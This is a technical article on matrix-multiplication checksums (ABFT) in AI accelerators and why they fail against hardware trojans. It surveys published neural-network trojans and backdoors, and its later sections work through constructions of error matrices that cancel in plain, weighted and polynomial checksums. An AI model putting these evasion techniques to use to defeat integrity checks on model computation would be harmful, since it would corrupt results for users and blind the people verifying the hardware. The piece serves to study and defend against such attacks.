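# Why matrix-multiplication checksums fail against adversaries who know the checking scheme

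## How a checksum tests a matrix product, and which faults it was built for

Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication. Each layer multiplies a matrix of weights, which are numbers set during training, by a matrix of activations, which are the values coming from the previous layer. The input matrices A and B are called the operands of the product C = AB. Programmers call the operation GEMM, for general matrix multiplication. *A Novel Fault-Tolerant Architecture for Tiled Matrix Multiplication* (Bal, Mummidi and colleagues, 2023) places it at the core of convolutional, recurrent and multi-layer networks. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also rely on it. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) describes how a transformer layer uses matrix products to form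 its queries, keys and values, to score queries against keys and to weight the values by those scores, and then passes the result through two more fully connected layers. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) cites an outside estimate of about 2.15 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations for training GPT-4, the vast majority of them in matrix products.

Accelerators are chips, or parts of chips, that multiply matrices quickly. A typical design is a grid of small units, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Intel's matrix unit for server processors performs up to 1,024 of these steps at once. In the layout known as a systolic array, operands move from unit to unit each clock cycle, partial sums travel down the columns, and finished entries of the product C come out at the bottom. If a unit adds incorrectly, it still passes its total on, and the program keeps running.

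A hardware trojan is malicious circuitry that someone adds to a chip during design or manufacture. *CITADEL* (2026), a paper on generating trojans to test detectors, describes a trojan as usually having a trigger that fires under rare conditions and a payload that then does the damage, for instance by overriding an output. According to IEEE's *Hardware security*, a trojan may occupy a few gates in a design of billions. This makes it hard to find by inspection, so checking the chip's results is an attractive alternative.

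### Carrying sums through the product

*Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations* (Huang and Abraham, 1984) introduced the standard low-overhead check on a matrix product. The method, still called algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT), encodes the matrices so that the multiplication also produces the data needed to check the result.

It starts before the multiplication. Add up each column of A and append the sums as an extra row at the bottom. Add up each row of B and append those sums as an extra column on the right. Then multiply the two enlarged matrices in the ordinary way. The result contains C, and around it an extra column and an extra row. In exact arithmetic the extra column equals the row sums of C and the extra row equals its column sums, because adding up and multiplying by a fixed matrix can go in either order. A 3×3 example with small integers:

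```
A and its column sums    B and its row sums     product

  1   2   0              2   1   3 |  6          4   1   7 | 12
  3   1   2              1   0   2 |  3         15   5  13 | 33
  0   1   4              4   1   1 |  6         17   4   6 | 27
 -----------                                    ------------------
  4   4   6                                     36  10  26 | 72
```

The 33 at the end of the second row came from multiplying the second row of A by the row sums of B: 3·6 + 1·3 + 2·6. The entries 15, 5 and 13 came from three separate calculations, and they also add up to 33.

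Now suppose a bit flips and the accelerator returns 29 where the 13 should be. The checker finds that the second row adds up to 49 against a carried sum of 33, and the third column to 42 against 26. Every other row and column agrees, so the wrong entry is where the second row crosses the third column. Both sums are too high by 16, so subtracting 16 from 29 restores the 13 without recomputing the product. This repair is safe for a single error because, as Huang and Abraham proved, any two different matrices with valid row and column sums differ in at least four places. A matrix with one wrong entry is therefore always closer to the right answer than to any other valid matrix.

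Many current versions keep only half of the scheme, the row check. If w is a column of ones, then Bw lists the row sums of B, and the row check tests whether Cw = A(Bw). *Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) uses this one-sided form and compares Cw with A(Bw) row by row. The vector w is called the check vector, and vectors other than all ones would also work.

A check vector that weights entries by position helps to locate errors. The row check alone shows which row is wrong and by how much, but not which column. Column sums identify the column when the result is a full matrix, but they are less useful when a matrix is multiplied by a single vector, because the result has only one dimension. *Fault-tolerant matrix arithmetic and signal processing on highly concurrent computing structures* gives this gap as a reason for a more general encoding, since the 1984 checksum could detect errors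 in matrix-vector products but could not correct them. Adding a second sum, weighted by position, fills the gap. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi, 2026) credits this sum to Jou and Abraham.

Gao and colleagues weight the columns 1, 2, 3 and so on. For the second row of the example, the weighted sum should be 1·15 + 2·5 + 3·13 = 64. With the wrong entry it is 112, so it is off by 48, while the plain sum is off by 16. The ratio 48/16 is 3, so the error is in the third column.

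The division only works if the row contains a single error. Suppose the accelerator adds 16 to both the first and third entries of that row. The plain sum is off by 32 and the weighted sum by 16 + 48 = 64. The ratio is 2, so the procedure wrongly locates the error in the middle entry and subtracts 32 from it. The resulting row is 31, −27, 29, which is wrong in all three entries but satisfies both the plain and the weighted sum. Column sums would still expose the errors, but a checker that relies only on the two row sums would accept the row. Gao and colleagues therefore explicitly assume at most one error per row in each detection cycle. Covering more errors requires more weight vectors, and Brent, Luk and Anfinson (1990), in *Checksum schemes for fault tolerant systolic computing*, showed that these must satisfy specific conditions of linear independence.

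### The faults it assumes

Huang and Abraham assumed that a faulty processor could output any values, but that at most one processor would be faulty within a given period. They thought this limit was reasonable if operators tested the machine regularly to find hidden failures. They left faults in memory and communication lines to error-correcting codes.

Huang and Abraham then arranged the work so that a single faulty processor could not cancel its own errors in the check. In their basic array, each processor computes one entry of the product, so one fault spoils one entry. The processors in the next row down add up the row for the check, so a faulty processor cannot offset its own error in the sum. When processors are scarce and each must compute many entries, errors from the same processor can cancel. Four entries at the corners of a rectangle are enough, because each error can be offset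 by another in its row and another in its column. A designer can avoid such patterns by choosing which entries each processor computes, but they proved that any 2n entries of an n×n checksum matrix contain one. To guarantee detection, each processor can therefore compute at most 2n − 1 entries, which requires at least n²/(2n − 1) processors, rounded up, or four for a 6×6 matrix.

Later work narrowed the fault model further. *New Encoding/Decoding Methods for Designing Fault-Tolerant Matrix Operations* treats the chance of more than two simultaneous faults as negligible. Gao and colleagues consider bit flips caused by cosmic rays and alpha particles in working logic, and Titopoulos and colleagues refer to "random hardware faults". In all this work, faults are few and their locations don't depend on how the check works.

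A checksum is very likely to catch random faults. The error matrix E is the difference between the returned matrix and the correct one. With the all-ones check vector, the row check passes exactly when every row of E sums to zero. A row with a single wrong entry always fails, because it sums to that entry's error. If a row has several wrong entries, it passes only if the last error equals the negative of the others' sum. Given the other errors, only one value of the last entry satisfies this. A fault that makes d bits of that entry random produces that value with probability at most 2⁻ᵈ, or 1 in 65,536 for sixteen bits.

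Huang and Abraham applied this argument to the worst case, a single processor that computes everything and may spoil every entry. A nonzero E then passes the check only if the same coincidence occurs in each of the n + 1 rows, and the probabilities multiply to (2⁻ᵈ)ⁿ⁺¹. Even if the fault randomises only one bit per entry, the check detects at least 75% of errors at n = 1, 99.9% at n = 9 and 99.99995% at n = 20. The check's strength comes from multiplying these probabilities, which is valid only if the errors in each row are random and independent of those in the other rows.

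Recent tests use the same fault model. Bal and colleagues injected random bit errors into products of 8-bit integer matrices, using 1,000 inputs, and their checksum detected every error without a false alarm. Their claim that ABFT guarantees complete detection for integers holds for a single wrong entry, but detecting two or more in the same row depends on chance. Titopoulos and colleagues flipped bits in randomly chosen registers at random moments while a simulated accelerator computed attention in floating point. Their check detected between 96.9% and 98.9% of the flips, and at most 0.51% went unnoticed. Most of the remainder were false alarms, which were possible because some flips landed in the checking logic.

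### What it costs

Multiplying two n×n matrices takes n³ multiplications. The one-sided check takes about n² additions to form Bw, n² multiplications to apply A to it, and n² additions to sum the rows of the returned C. That is roughly 3/n of the work of the product, or less than a tenth of a percent at n = 4,096, a common width in language models. The overhead of Huang and Abraham's hardware array also shrinks toward zero as matrices grow, because the extra processors make up about 2/n of the total.

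Measured overheads are much higher than a count of arithmetic operations would suggest. On Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI accelerator, Gao and colleagues report an average slowdown of 11.98% for their complete fault-tolerant multiplication, against more than 200% for duplicated execution. The overhead is high largely because accelerators multiply very fast, while a check still has to read the matrices. Napolean and colleagues measured this on an Nvidia H100 with a related test, which compares sums over random groups of rows and columns after an unmodified library routine has finished. For one layer of the language model Llama-2-7B, the test took 0.62 to 0.69 milliseconds and the product itself took 0.46 to 0.47. The relative overhead is far lower for larger products, but it also depends on the shape of the matrices and on whether the check processes the numbers while they are already being moved.

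Building the adders into the multiplier avoids the second reading. Bal and colleagues did this in two of their own designs, which increased chip area by less than 2% and added one clock cycle per block of the matrix. Power use rose by 1.3% in one design and 7.2% in the other.

### Why data centres still want it

Silent data corruption, in which hardware returns a wrong result without any sign of an error, is the reason to accept even a 12% overhead. Error-correcting codes protect stored data but do not cover arithmetic mistakes. Silent data corruption is now routine in large training runs. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini.

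Ma and colleagues also obtained fifteen machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and trained models on them and on healthy machines. During pre-training, the loss, which engineers watch to see whether a model is learning, was nearly identical on healthy and faulty machines, even though the models' weights drifted apart. In one fine-tuning run on a faulty machine, the loss spiked near the end, and the finished model scored zero on a question-answering test. Watching the loss is evidently not enough to catch these faults, so the natural thing to try is checking each matrix product.

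In Ma and colleagues' own trial, a plain checksum at 32-bit precision raised frequent alarms on only one of the fifteen machines. Floating-point checks must allow a tolerance for rounding, and according to Khosla, they attributed the misses to errors small enough to fall within that tolerance.

Real faults also fit poorly with the model's assumption that errors are few and independent. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in the logic gates of a data-centre GPU, using more than three million simulator hours. About half of the corrupted values had become zeros. Among the remaining ordinary bit flips, fewer than 40% changed only one bit. Wrong values recurred at regular spacings in memory, and a defect in the control logic often corrupted 20 to 75% of the output from one of the GPU's processor blocks.

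This hurts correction far more than detection. Locating an error by ratio fails as soon as a row contains several errors. Detection mostly still works, because a row of C that turns to zeros disagrees with its carried sum unless its true sum was zero. However, if a defect zeroes the entire enlarged product, including the carried sums, every comparison is 0 = 0 and the check passes. Whether this can happen depends on how the chip lays out its work, and an engineer can prevent it by computing the sums elsewhere, as Huang and Abraham did in 1984.

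So the checksum can handle errors that are numerous, large or even patterned, but the probability argument requires them to be unrelated to the check vector w. Errors from a cosmic ray or a worn-out wire meet that condition. A trojan's designer who knows that w is all ones can violate it by choosing errors that sum to zero in each row.

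## Listing where a trojan can act and what it can see

A trojan can get past a checksum by introducing errors that sum to zero. It can also alter the numbers before the check begins or after it ends, and better arithmetic in the check would not catch these changes. Evaluating a checksum therefore requires knowing where on the chip a trojan might sit and which signals reach it there.

*TPAD* (Wu, Ganesan and colleagues, 2015) presents a design for catching trojans in any digital chip and explains why checks built for accidental faults cannot be relied on to catch them. Such a check has three parts: the circuit that does the work, a predictor that computes a property the output should have, and a checker that compares the two. Fault-tolerant designs generally assume that only one of these parts is faulty at a time, but a trojan's designer can tamper with all three. If the predicted property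 is the number of ones in the output, a trojan can turn one bit on and another off without changing the count. An attacker who can work out the predictor can also change the output and the prediction together so that they still match.

The row check has the same three parts. The multiplier produces C, the calculation A(Bw) predicts the row sums of C, and a comparator checks for a mismatch.

### One layer, five places

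In a typical accelerator, software on an ordinary processor keeps the model's weights in main memory. For each layer, a loading circuit copies some of the weights and activations into a small buffer on the accelerator. The activations form a matrix A, with one row per input, and the weights form a matrix B. The accelerator multiplies A by B and carries out the row check at some point in the process. It then applies the layer's remaining operations and writes the result back to memory for the next layer to use. In a classifier, the last layer outputs a score for each possible answer, and the classifier picks the answer with the highest score.

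A trojan can act at five places along this path:

| Where it acts | What it changes | Could a checksum notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Operands, before the checksums exist | Weights or activations on their way to the multiplier | Only if the checksum comes from an earlier, correct copy |
| Product | Entries of C | Yes, unless the errors cancel in the sums or fall within the tolerance |
| Checksums | Bw, A(Bw) or Cw | Yes, unless the trojan makes them match a wrong product |
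| Comparison | The signal that reports a mismatch | No |
| Result, after the check | Entries of C, or anything computed from them | No |

Researchers have demonstrated neural-network trojans at several of these places and measured the damage to the network. None of them tested a trojan on an accelerator protected by ABFT, so any claim about what a checksum would have done is an inference from where the trojan acts.

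### Weights that change on the way in

*Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) describes a trojan placed in the loading circuit of a commercial Xilinx accelerator that runs on a reconfigurable chip. As the weights of a traffic-sign recognition network streamed in, the trojan replaced 30 of the network's parameters (0.069%). The network then read a stop sign as a right-of-way sign when the image contained a certain patch, which covered 6.25% of the picture. The attack worked on 78.15% of such images. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 94%, the same as for the unmodified 8-bit version of the network. The trojan added 0.24% to the circuit and no clock cycles.

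The copy of the model in main memory never changed, so a cryptographic hash of that copy would still match. The multiplier worked correctly on the weights it received. Whether a checksum would detect the tampering depends on which weights it was computed from.

In the 3×3 example, with B as the weights, suppose a trojan changes the 0 in the middle of B to a 5 on its way into the buffer. The second row of the product becomes 15, 10, 13, which adds up to 38. If the accelerator sums the rows of B after the change, it gets 8 for the middle row instead of 3, so the carried sum is 3·6 + 1·8 + 2·6 = 38 and the check passes. If the row sums come from the original weights, the carried sum is still 33 and the check fails.

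Some ABFT designs form their checksums early. *Making Convolutions Resilient via Algorithm-Based Error Detection Techniques* (2020) describes a scheme for convolutional networks with checksums for both the weights and the inputs, and reports that it protects the storage and transport of the data as well as the computation. If a network's weights are fixed, the owner can even compute Bw once, before the weights reach the accelerator.

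A precomputed Bw would probably have exposed this trojan. Warnecke and colleagues found that most of the altered weights fed a single output, the score for the target class. If all of them did, the row sum would be off by the change in that score, so the check would fail whenever the trojan changed the score, even on ordinary images without the patch, because the swap happens every time the accelerator runs the target model. However, the attackers had no checksum to evade. An attacker who expected one could look for weight changes that leave Bw unchanged.

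Changes to the activations, A, are harder to detect. If a trojan alters A in the buffer and the accelerator then uses the altered A to compute both AB and A(Bw), then (AB)w and A(Bw) agree for any w. To notice the change, the checker needs its own copy of A, or column sums of A from before the alteration. Nobody can prepare these in advance because the activations are new for every input.

### Errors in the product

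A checksum has the best chance of catching trojans that corrupt the product itself. Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, described what they believed to be the first hardware trojan aimed at a neural network, and it could corrupt the product in this way. It left the weights unchanged and altered the operations of a few chosen neurons inside a layer. In simulations on a network that reads handwritten digits, altering on average 0.03% of the fifth layer's 5,880 neurons, or about two, was enough to make the network misread a chosen image. Its answers on the ordinary test images did not change.

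Clements and Lao considered two kinds of target, the multipliers and the activation function that follows them. The row check can detect an altered multiplier that produces a wrong entry in the matrix product C, but it does not cover an altered activation function, which leaves C correct and corrupts the values computed from it.

In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) put a trojan inside an accelerator's last matrix-vector unit, just after the multiplication, where it alters the scores before they leave the unit. They inserted it through FINN, an open-source tool that turns a trained network into an accelerator design, and ran the results on a small reconfigurable board. The trojan counts inputs and acts either on every fifth image or on every image from the fifth onwards. They tried three effects on two networks, one for handwritten digits (MNIST), which scored 92.96% without the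 trojan, and one for small photographs (CIFAR-10), which scored 84.19%.

| Effect on the scores | When it acts | Accuracy lost, MNIST (points) | Accuracy lost, CIFAR-10 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds to one class | Every fifth image | 16.76 | 14.39 |
| Adds to one class | From the fifth image on | 82.84 | 74.19 |
| Swaps two classes | Every fifth image | 3.29 | 2.81 |
| Swaps two classes | From the fifth image on | 18.22 | 15.22 |
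| Subtracts from one class | Every fifth image | 1.53 | 0.90 |
| Subtracts from one class | From the fifth image on | 8.63 | 5.35 |

Adding a large number to one class's score makes the network give the same answer every time, so it is right about one time in ten on both datasets, which have ten classes each. Subtracting from that score mainly hurts images that belong to the class. An operator would soon notice a classifier that always gives the same answer, but a loss of one or two points of accuracy could pass for normal variation.

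In the digit network, the trojans used up to 6.71% more of the chip's logic tables and up to 7.49% more of its storage cells. In the larger network, these increases were at most 2.50% and 3.98%. Speed fell by at most 3.5%.

A checksum that compares the scores as they leave the unit should catch an addition or a subtraction, since either changes the row sum by the amount added or subtracted. Swapping two scores leaves their sum unchanged, so it passes the plain all-ones check, even though these attackers were not trying to fool a checksum. A sum weighted by position would detect the swap. If classes 3 and 7 trade places, for example, the weighted sum changes by four times the difference between their scores. A checksum that reads the scores earlier, between the multiplication and the trojan, misses all three effects. A buyer told that a check covers "the matrix unit" therefore has to ask which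 wires it reads.

According to Ahmed and colleagues, FINN's verification missed the trojan because it simulates a single input and resets the design each time, so the counter never reaches five. A checksum that runs alongside every multiplication avoids this weakness because it is also running when the trojan activates. Wu and colleagues argue for the same reason that chips should be checked in operation as well as before delivery. Ahmed and colleagues leave it to future work to evaluate checkers as a countermeasure.

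### The checksums and the comparison

The checksums are numbers on the same chip, and a trojan can change them too. Changing only a checksum raises a false alarm, so an attacker gains more by changing the checksum and the product together. In the 3×3 example, a faulty 29 in place of the 13 raised the second row's sum from 33 to 49. If the trojan also changes the carried sum to 49, the check passes.

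How easy this is depends on which hardware computes which values. *FT-CNN* (2020), a fault-tolerant scheme for convolutional networks, computes checksums of the inputs and weights, derives the output's checksums from them, and then compares these with the output. In the 1984 scheme, the carried sums pass through the same kind of hardware as the product. That is safe when only one processor can be faulty, but a trojan's designer can put the same flaw in every processor or connect two of them.

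*Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on accelerators and defences against them, describes a related weakness in checksums that protect stored weights. Several designs use a sum or a parity bit, which requires far fewer resources than a cryptographic hash. An adversary who can flip several bits, or flip the checksum bits themselves, can defeat these checks.

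The comparison is an even smaller target because a checker typically reduces its findings to a signal that means "mismatch" or "no mismatch", however large the matrices are. Wu and colleagues note that if a single bit carries this signal, an adversary can attack that bit. They also reject self-testing checkers, a standard remedy from fault-tolerant design, because a trojan inside such a checker can make its output look valid. No choice of check vector prevents these attacks, and the practical answer is to put the comparison on hardware that the trojan does not control. None of the neural-network trojans described in this section attacks a comparison, presumably because the researchers had no checksum to defeat.

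### Results that change after the check

A trojan in the path to memory can alter a result after it has passed the check. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (2024) credits Zhao and colleagues with a trojan in the memory control unit, the circuit that moves data between the accelerator and main memory. Lee and colleagues also describe trojans in the memory controller that modify a layer's outputs as the chip writes them back, after that layer's check has passed. The next layer reads the altered values as its operands, and if it computes its checksums from them, its check passes too. Warnecke's trojan used the same gap between checks to attack weights.

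Carrying the old sums forward would close part of this gap if layers contained only matrix products, but most layers also apply a nonlinear function in between. The common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so a row's sum before this step does not determine its sum afterward. A designer must either check this step separately or trust the hardware that performs it.

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits an attack between the model and the chip. The attacker slightly alters the weights so that one to three chosen neurons respond strongly to a small square in the image. On its own, the altered model gave the attacker's chosen answer for at most 0.6% of images with the square. The hardware part reads only the sign or the exponent (the part of a floating-point number that sets its scale) of those neurons' values. When the values are high enough, it raises the final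 score of the attacker's chosen class. On the trojaned hardware, the attack succeeded on 100% of images when it used one neuron and on 93 to 100% when it used three.

A checksum would accept this attack's altered weights if the owner computed Bw from them, because it tests only whether the weights were multiplied correctly. The raised score is a large error in a single entry, so a row check that reads the scores after the change should catch it easily. A check on the last layer's product that finishes before the change would miss it.

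Amgain and colleagues tested defences that examine the model or its answers and found that they performed about as well as guessing. They did not try hardware tests, which they considered impractical against such a small trojan. They estimated that the trojan added at most 0.10% to the accelerator's area and 3.39% to its power use, both on the smallest of their three accelerators. The three-neuron trojan has the same absolute size on each accelerator, and it took up less than 0.01% of the area on the largest. Larger chips give an attacker more room to hide a trojan, so we can infer little about how complicated it can be from a low percentage.

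Attacks like these have been reported only in the laboratory. Amgain and colleagues acknowledge that such incidents have not been widely observed on deep-learning accelerators, although they cite documented backdoors in other chips. The attack by Warnecke and colleagues also requires access both to the design or the factory and to the device in use, which they consider within reach of states and large corporations.

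### What the attacker knows

These attackers know very different amounts about the neural network. Clements and Lao assume an attacker who knows its structure and weights but has none of its data. Amgain and colleagues assume full access to the model and a few clean inputs. The FINN-Tro attacker has neither the trained model nor the training data and still ruins the model's accuracy. Keeping the model secret is therefore weak protection, and whether a checksum works depends on what the attacker knows about the check.

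At the lowest level, the attacker knows the checking algorithm. They know that the chip runs a row check, where it forms the sums and when it compares them. This is enough to choose a place for the trojan that the check doesn't cover. The algorithm is also very hard to hide from the chip's manufacturer because, as Wu and colleagues note, a factory can reconstruct the circuit from the layout.

The next level adds the check vector w and the tolerance, which an attacker needs to design errors in the product that pass the check. Anyone who knows classical ABFT knows that w is all ones. The tolerance is zero for integers, and for floating-point numbers an attacker can often estimate it from the number format and the size of the matrices. An operator could hide w from the chip's makers by loading a different one after the chip leaves the factory. But a check vector that stays the same for years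 gives attackers time to learn it and update a trojan in the field. Warnecke's trojan lay dormant until someone programmed it in the field, because the attackers did not know the model at the time of manufacture.

The highest level covers secrets the checker draws at runtime, such as a fresh random vector for each product. If the checker tests only some products, its choice of which ones must also stay secret, because a trojan that knew would act only on the unchecked ones. Whether the attacker learns these secrets depends on wiring and timing. A random vector gives no protection if it reaches the trojan before the accelerator has committed to its answer.

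The trojans above suggest that a trojan needs to observe very little. Warnecke's trojan recognises its target by the memory addresses in the load instructions, HAMLOCK reads a few bits of a few numbers, and FINN-Tro keeps a count. Lee and colleagues list other triggers, including rare data values, sequences of rare inputs and repeated access to the same address. Recovering a hidden check from the numbers a trojan observes would take much more circuitry. Wu and colleagues considered a trojan that records the check bits of their own randomised code and solves equations for its structure, and they expected inspection after manufacture to find a circuit that large. Because that expectation depends on the circuit's size, it becomes less reassuring as chips grow.

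Their results also show why the levels need separate tests, because a detection rate for attackers without detailed knowledge of the chip is weak evidence about attackers who have it. On one type of accelerator, *TPAD* detected 99.998% of trojans whose designers needed no such knowledge. Against attackers who had it, Wu and colleagues relied on settings that the operator programs after manufacture, and reported preventing 96.2% to 99.98% of the specific attacks they simulated.

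## Finding the errors that a known checksum accepts

An attacker who knows the check vector w can calculate which wrong products will pass. Suppose the accelerator should return C but returns C + E. The checker multiplies this by w and gets Cw + Ew, while the carried sums A(Bw) still equal Cw. In exact arithmetic, the two sides agree if and only if Ew = 0. This condition doesn't involve A or B, so an error that satisfies it passes for every pair of operands. The attacker can choose E before the chip is made, and the trojan can add it without reading any data.

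A two-sided check also compares column sums, so an undetected error E must also satisfy uᵀE = 0, where u is the vector that weights the rows. In the classical scheme u is also all ones, so every row and every column of E must sum to zero.

### How much room the conditions leave

An adversary can easily construct such an error matrix with m rows and n columns. They fill in everything except the last row and last column with any numbers, then choose the last column so that each row sums to zero and the last row so that each column sums to zero. The corner entry belongs to both the last row and the last column, but both requirements give it the same value.

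The attacker therefore has (m − 1)(n − 1) free choices, and this is the dimension of the space of accepted errors. For the 3×3 product used as an example so far, it is four. If the attacker picks 2, −5, 1 and 3, the rest follows:

```
error matrix E          wrong product C + E

  2  -5 |  3              6  -4  10 | 12
  1   3 | -4             16   8   9 | 33
 -------+----            14   6   7 | 27
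 -3   2 |  1             ----------------
                         36  10  26
```

All nine entries are wrong, and all six sums are right.

Counting equations gives the same dimension. The m row conditions and n column conditions include one redundancy, since adding up either set gives the same result, that the whole matrix sums to zero. That leaves m + n − 1 independent constraints. A 4096×4096 product has 16,777,216 entries and only 8,191 constraints, so the accepted errors fill 16,769,025 dimensions, or 99.95% of the total. In *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017) also set up the classical scheme as a system of equations, and they point out that ruling out every wrong product would take n² independent constraints for an n×n matrix, which amounts to checking each entry.

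The very high detection rates for random faults are still correct. Suppose the entries are 32-bit integers that wrap around on overflow, and a fault replaces E with uniformly random values. The chance that E meets all 8,191 constraints is 2⁻²⁶²¹¹². But an error from the accepted space always passes. Gay, Karp and colleagues (2020), in *Error control scheme for malicious and natural faults in cryptographic modules*, explain that engineers judge a code's reliability on the average case and its security on the worst case. They measure security by the highest probability that any nonzero error escapes detection, which is 1 for every linear code.

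Matrices with valid checksums form a linear code because adding two of them gives another matrix with valid checksums. Karpovsky (2018), in *Lecture 16*, notes that any codeword of a linear code can serve as an undetectable error. An attacker can therefore add any matrix with correct row and column sums without being detected.

Some designs compare fewer numbers and so accept even more errors. *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs* (2021) describes "global" ABFT, which adds up the entire output matrix and compares a single total. An attacker can then add δ to any entry and subtract it from any other without changing the total. Comparing a single number can also miss accidental faults. An earlier version of Khosla's detector reduced all the row sums to one number and caught none of 1,800 test errors in the sign or the digits of a floating-point value.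 The detector caught 155 of 200 single sign flips when it compared row by row.

A check that compares sums only modulo a fixed number also accepts any row whose errors add up to a multiple of that number. *Efficient Soft-Error Detection for Low-precision Deep Learning Recommendation Models* (2021) presents such a row check for 8-bit matrices. If the modulus were 127, the check would miss an attacker adding 127 to a single entry, a change that a plain sum would always catch.

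### The smallest patterns

If only the row check is in use, the attacker can evade it by changing two entries, adding δ to one and subtracting δ from another in the same row. If the check vector w is not all ones, the attacker scales the two changes so that they cancel in the weighted sum. For example, if the columns have weights 2 and 5, adding 5 to the first entry and subtracting 2 from the second changes the sum by 10 − 10 = 0. If w contains a zero, the check ignores the corresponding column, so the attacker can change a single entry there undetected.

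In a classifier's last layer, each row holds the scores for one input, so this small pattern can change the predicted class. The attacker subtracts δ from the correct class's score and adds it to another's, with δ larger than half the gap between the two scores. When the accelerator processes one input at a time, the result is a single vector, and a plain-sum check constrains only the total of its scores. With ten classes, the attacker can set nine scores freely and choose the tenth to keep the total unchanged. Swapping two scores, as Ahmed and colleagues' trojan can do, is a special case.

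Checking the columns as well raises the minimum to four entries at the corners of a rectangle, with changes of +δ, −δ, −δ and +δ. In the example, take δ = 5, the first two rows and the first and third columns:

```
correct product           wrong product

  4   1   7 | 12            9   1   2 | 12
 15   5  13 | 33           10   5  18 | 33
 17   4   6 | 27           17   4   6 | 27
 ----------------          ----------------
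 36  10  26                36  10  26
```

This pattern involves two rows, so an attacker who wants to change one input's result must also disturb the result of another input in the same batch. That might be a problem if the attack must go unnoticed, but it could suit an attacker who wants two people's results to change in opposite directions.

Longer patterns of errors can also go undetected. Huang and Abraham describe undetectable errors as loops that go from one altered entry to another in the same row, then to another in that entry's column, and keep alternating until they return to the start. If the errors alternate between +δ and −δ along the loop, every row and column sum stays the same. The shortest loop is a rectangle, and the next shortest has six entries in three rows and three columns.

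Ji and colleagues give an example that requires no attacker. The correct product has rows (5, 6) and (7, 6). A fault swaps the columns, giving rows (6, 5) and (6, 7), and every row and column sum still matches. They note that faults in a memory's address circuitry commonly cause such swaps. The column check misses this one because both columns sum to 12. Swapping columns with different sums would still pass the row check but fail the column check.

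The position-weighted sum, with weights 1, 2, 3 and so on, catches errors of +δ and −δ in the same row but misses errors of δ, −2δ and δ in three adjacent columns. The plain sum changes by δ − 2δ + δ = 0, and if the first of the three columns has weight j, the weighted sum changes by jδ − 2(j + 1)δ + (j + 2)δ, which is also 0. With δ = 4, the second row of the example changes from 15, 5, 13 to 19, −3, 17, but its plain sum is still 33 and its weighted sum still 64. An attacker who wants every change to be the same size can instead alter four adjacent columns by δ, −δ, −δ and δ.

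### Why more weightings do not close the gap

A designer can keep adding weightings, such as the square of the column number. If the check uses d independent weightings on each side, the accepted errors form a space of dimension (m − d)(n − d), which is positive as long as d is smaller than both m and n.

Well-chosen weightings force the attacker to alter more entries. In *Algorithmic Fault Tolerance Using the Lanczos Method*, Boley, Brent and colleagues (1992) proved that d weightings built from polynomials of increasing degree detect up to d errors in any matrix row, as long as the checksums themselves stay intact. The proof uses the fact that a nonzero polynomial of degree below d cannot be zero at d different points. A wrong row that passes must therefore have at least d + 1 errors. The same applies to columns, so each of the d + 1 or more columns containing those errors must also have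 at least d + 1 errors. The attacker must therefore alter at least (d + 1)² entries in total.

An attacker can always reach this minimum. For two weightings on each side, take the pattern 1, −2, 1 along a row and the same pattern down a column, and multiply them:

```
error matrix E            wrong product C + E

  1  -2   1                 5  -1   8
 -2   4  -2                13   9  11
  1  -2   1                18   2   7
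```

The wrong product has the same plain and weighted sums as the correct one, in every row and every column. Using only two of the three rows is not enough. *Grid-like Error-Correcting Codes for Matrix Multiplication with Better Correcting Capability* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives a pattern with rows (1, −2, 1) and (−1, 2, −1), which preserves the plain and weighted row sums and the plain column sums. The weighted column sums still detect it, because the first one changes by 1·1 − 2·1 = −1. With three weightings, the pattern along each side becomes 1, −3, 3, −1, and the full error has sixteen entries.

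For a 4096×4096 product, the numbers develop as follows:

| Weightings on each side | Independent constraints | Dimension of accepted errors | Share of all dimensions | Fewest altered entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,191 | 16,769,025 | 99.95% | 4 |
| 2 | 16,380 | 16,760,836 | 99.90% | 9 |
| 10 | 81,820 | 16,695,396 | 99.51% | 121 |
| 100 | 809,200 | 15,968,016 | 95.18% | 10,201 |

Using a hundred weightings on each side would add roughly 15% to the arithmetic, based on the earlier estimate of 3/n for a single one-sided check. The attacker would then have to alter 10,201 entries, but that is only 0.06% of the matrix, and a trojan in a unit that computes thousands of entries can alter many of them. To eliminate every accepted error, the number of weightings d would have to equal the number of rows or columns, and the check would then take at least as much work as repeating the multiplication.

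Precision drops before that. Boley and colleagues calculated that with six weightings based on powers of the position, one version of their check values has at least five fewer accurate digits than the data. Better-scaled polynomials reduce this loss but do not change the dimension of the space of accepted errors.

A checksum could instead be nonlinear. Codes of this kind exist and are called robust. Karpovsky compares two small codes, each with four valid three-bit words. The linear code contains 000, 011, 100 and 111, and flipping the last two bits always turns one valid word into another. Replacing 011 with 010 makes the code nonlinear, and the same flip then goes undetected only for 100 and 111, half of the valid words.

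This idea is hard to apply to ABFT, because ABFT saves computation only when the checksum passes through the multiplication unchanged, which requires linearity. For example, predicting the sum of the squares in a row of C involves every pair of entries in the matching row of A. For square matrices, that is about as much work as computing the row again. Robust codes also rely on the attacker not seeing the data. Karpovsky's probabilities assume that all messages are equally likely, but a trojan on the output wires can read the actual values and inject an error only when the check will accept it.

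### Changing the result and its checksum together

So far we have assumed that the carried sums are correct. If the trojan can change them too, the errors no longer have to cancel. It can add any matrix E to the product and Ew to the carried sums, and each row will still agree with its sum. The check therefore accepts every error matrix, a space of mn dimensions.

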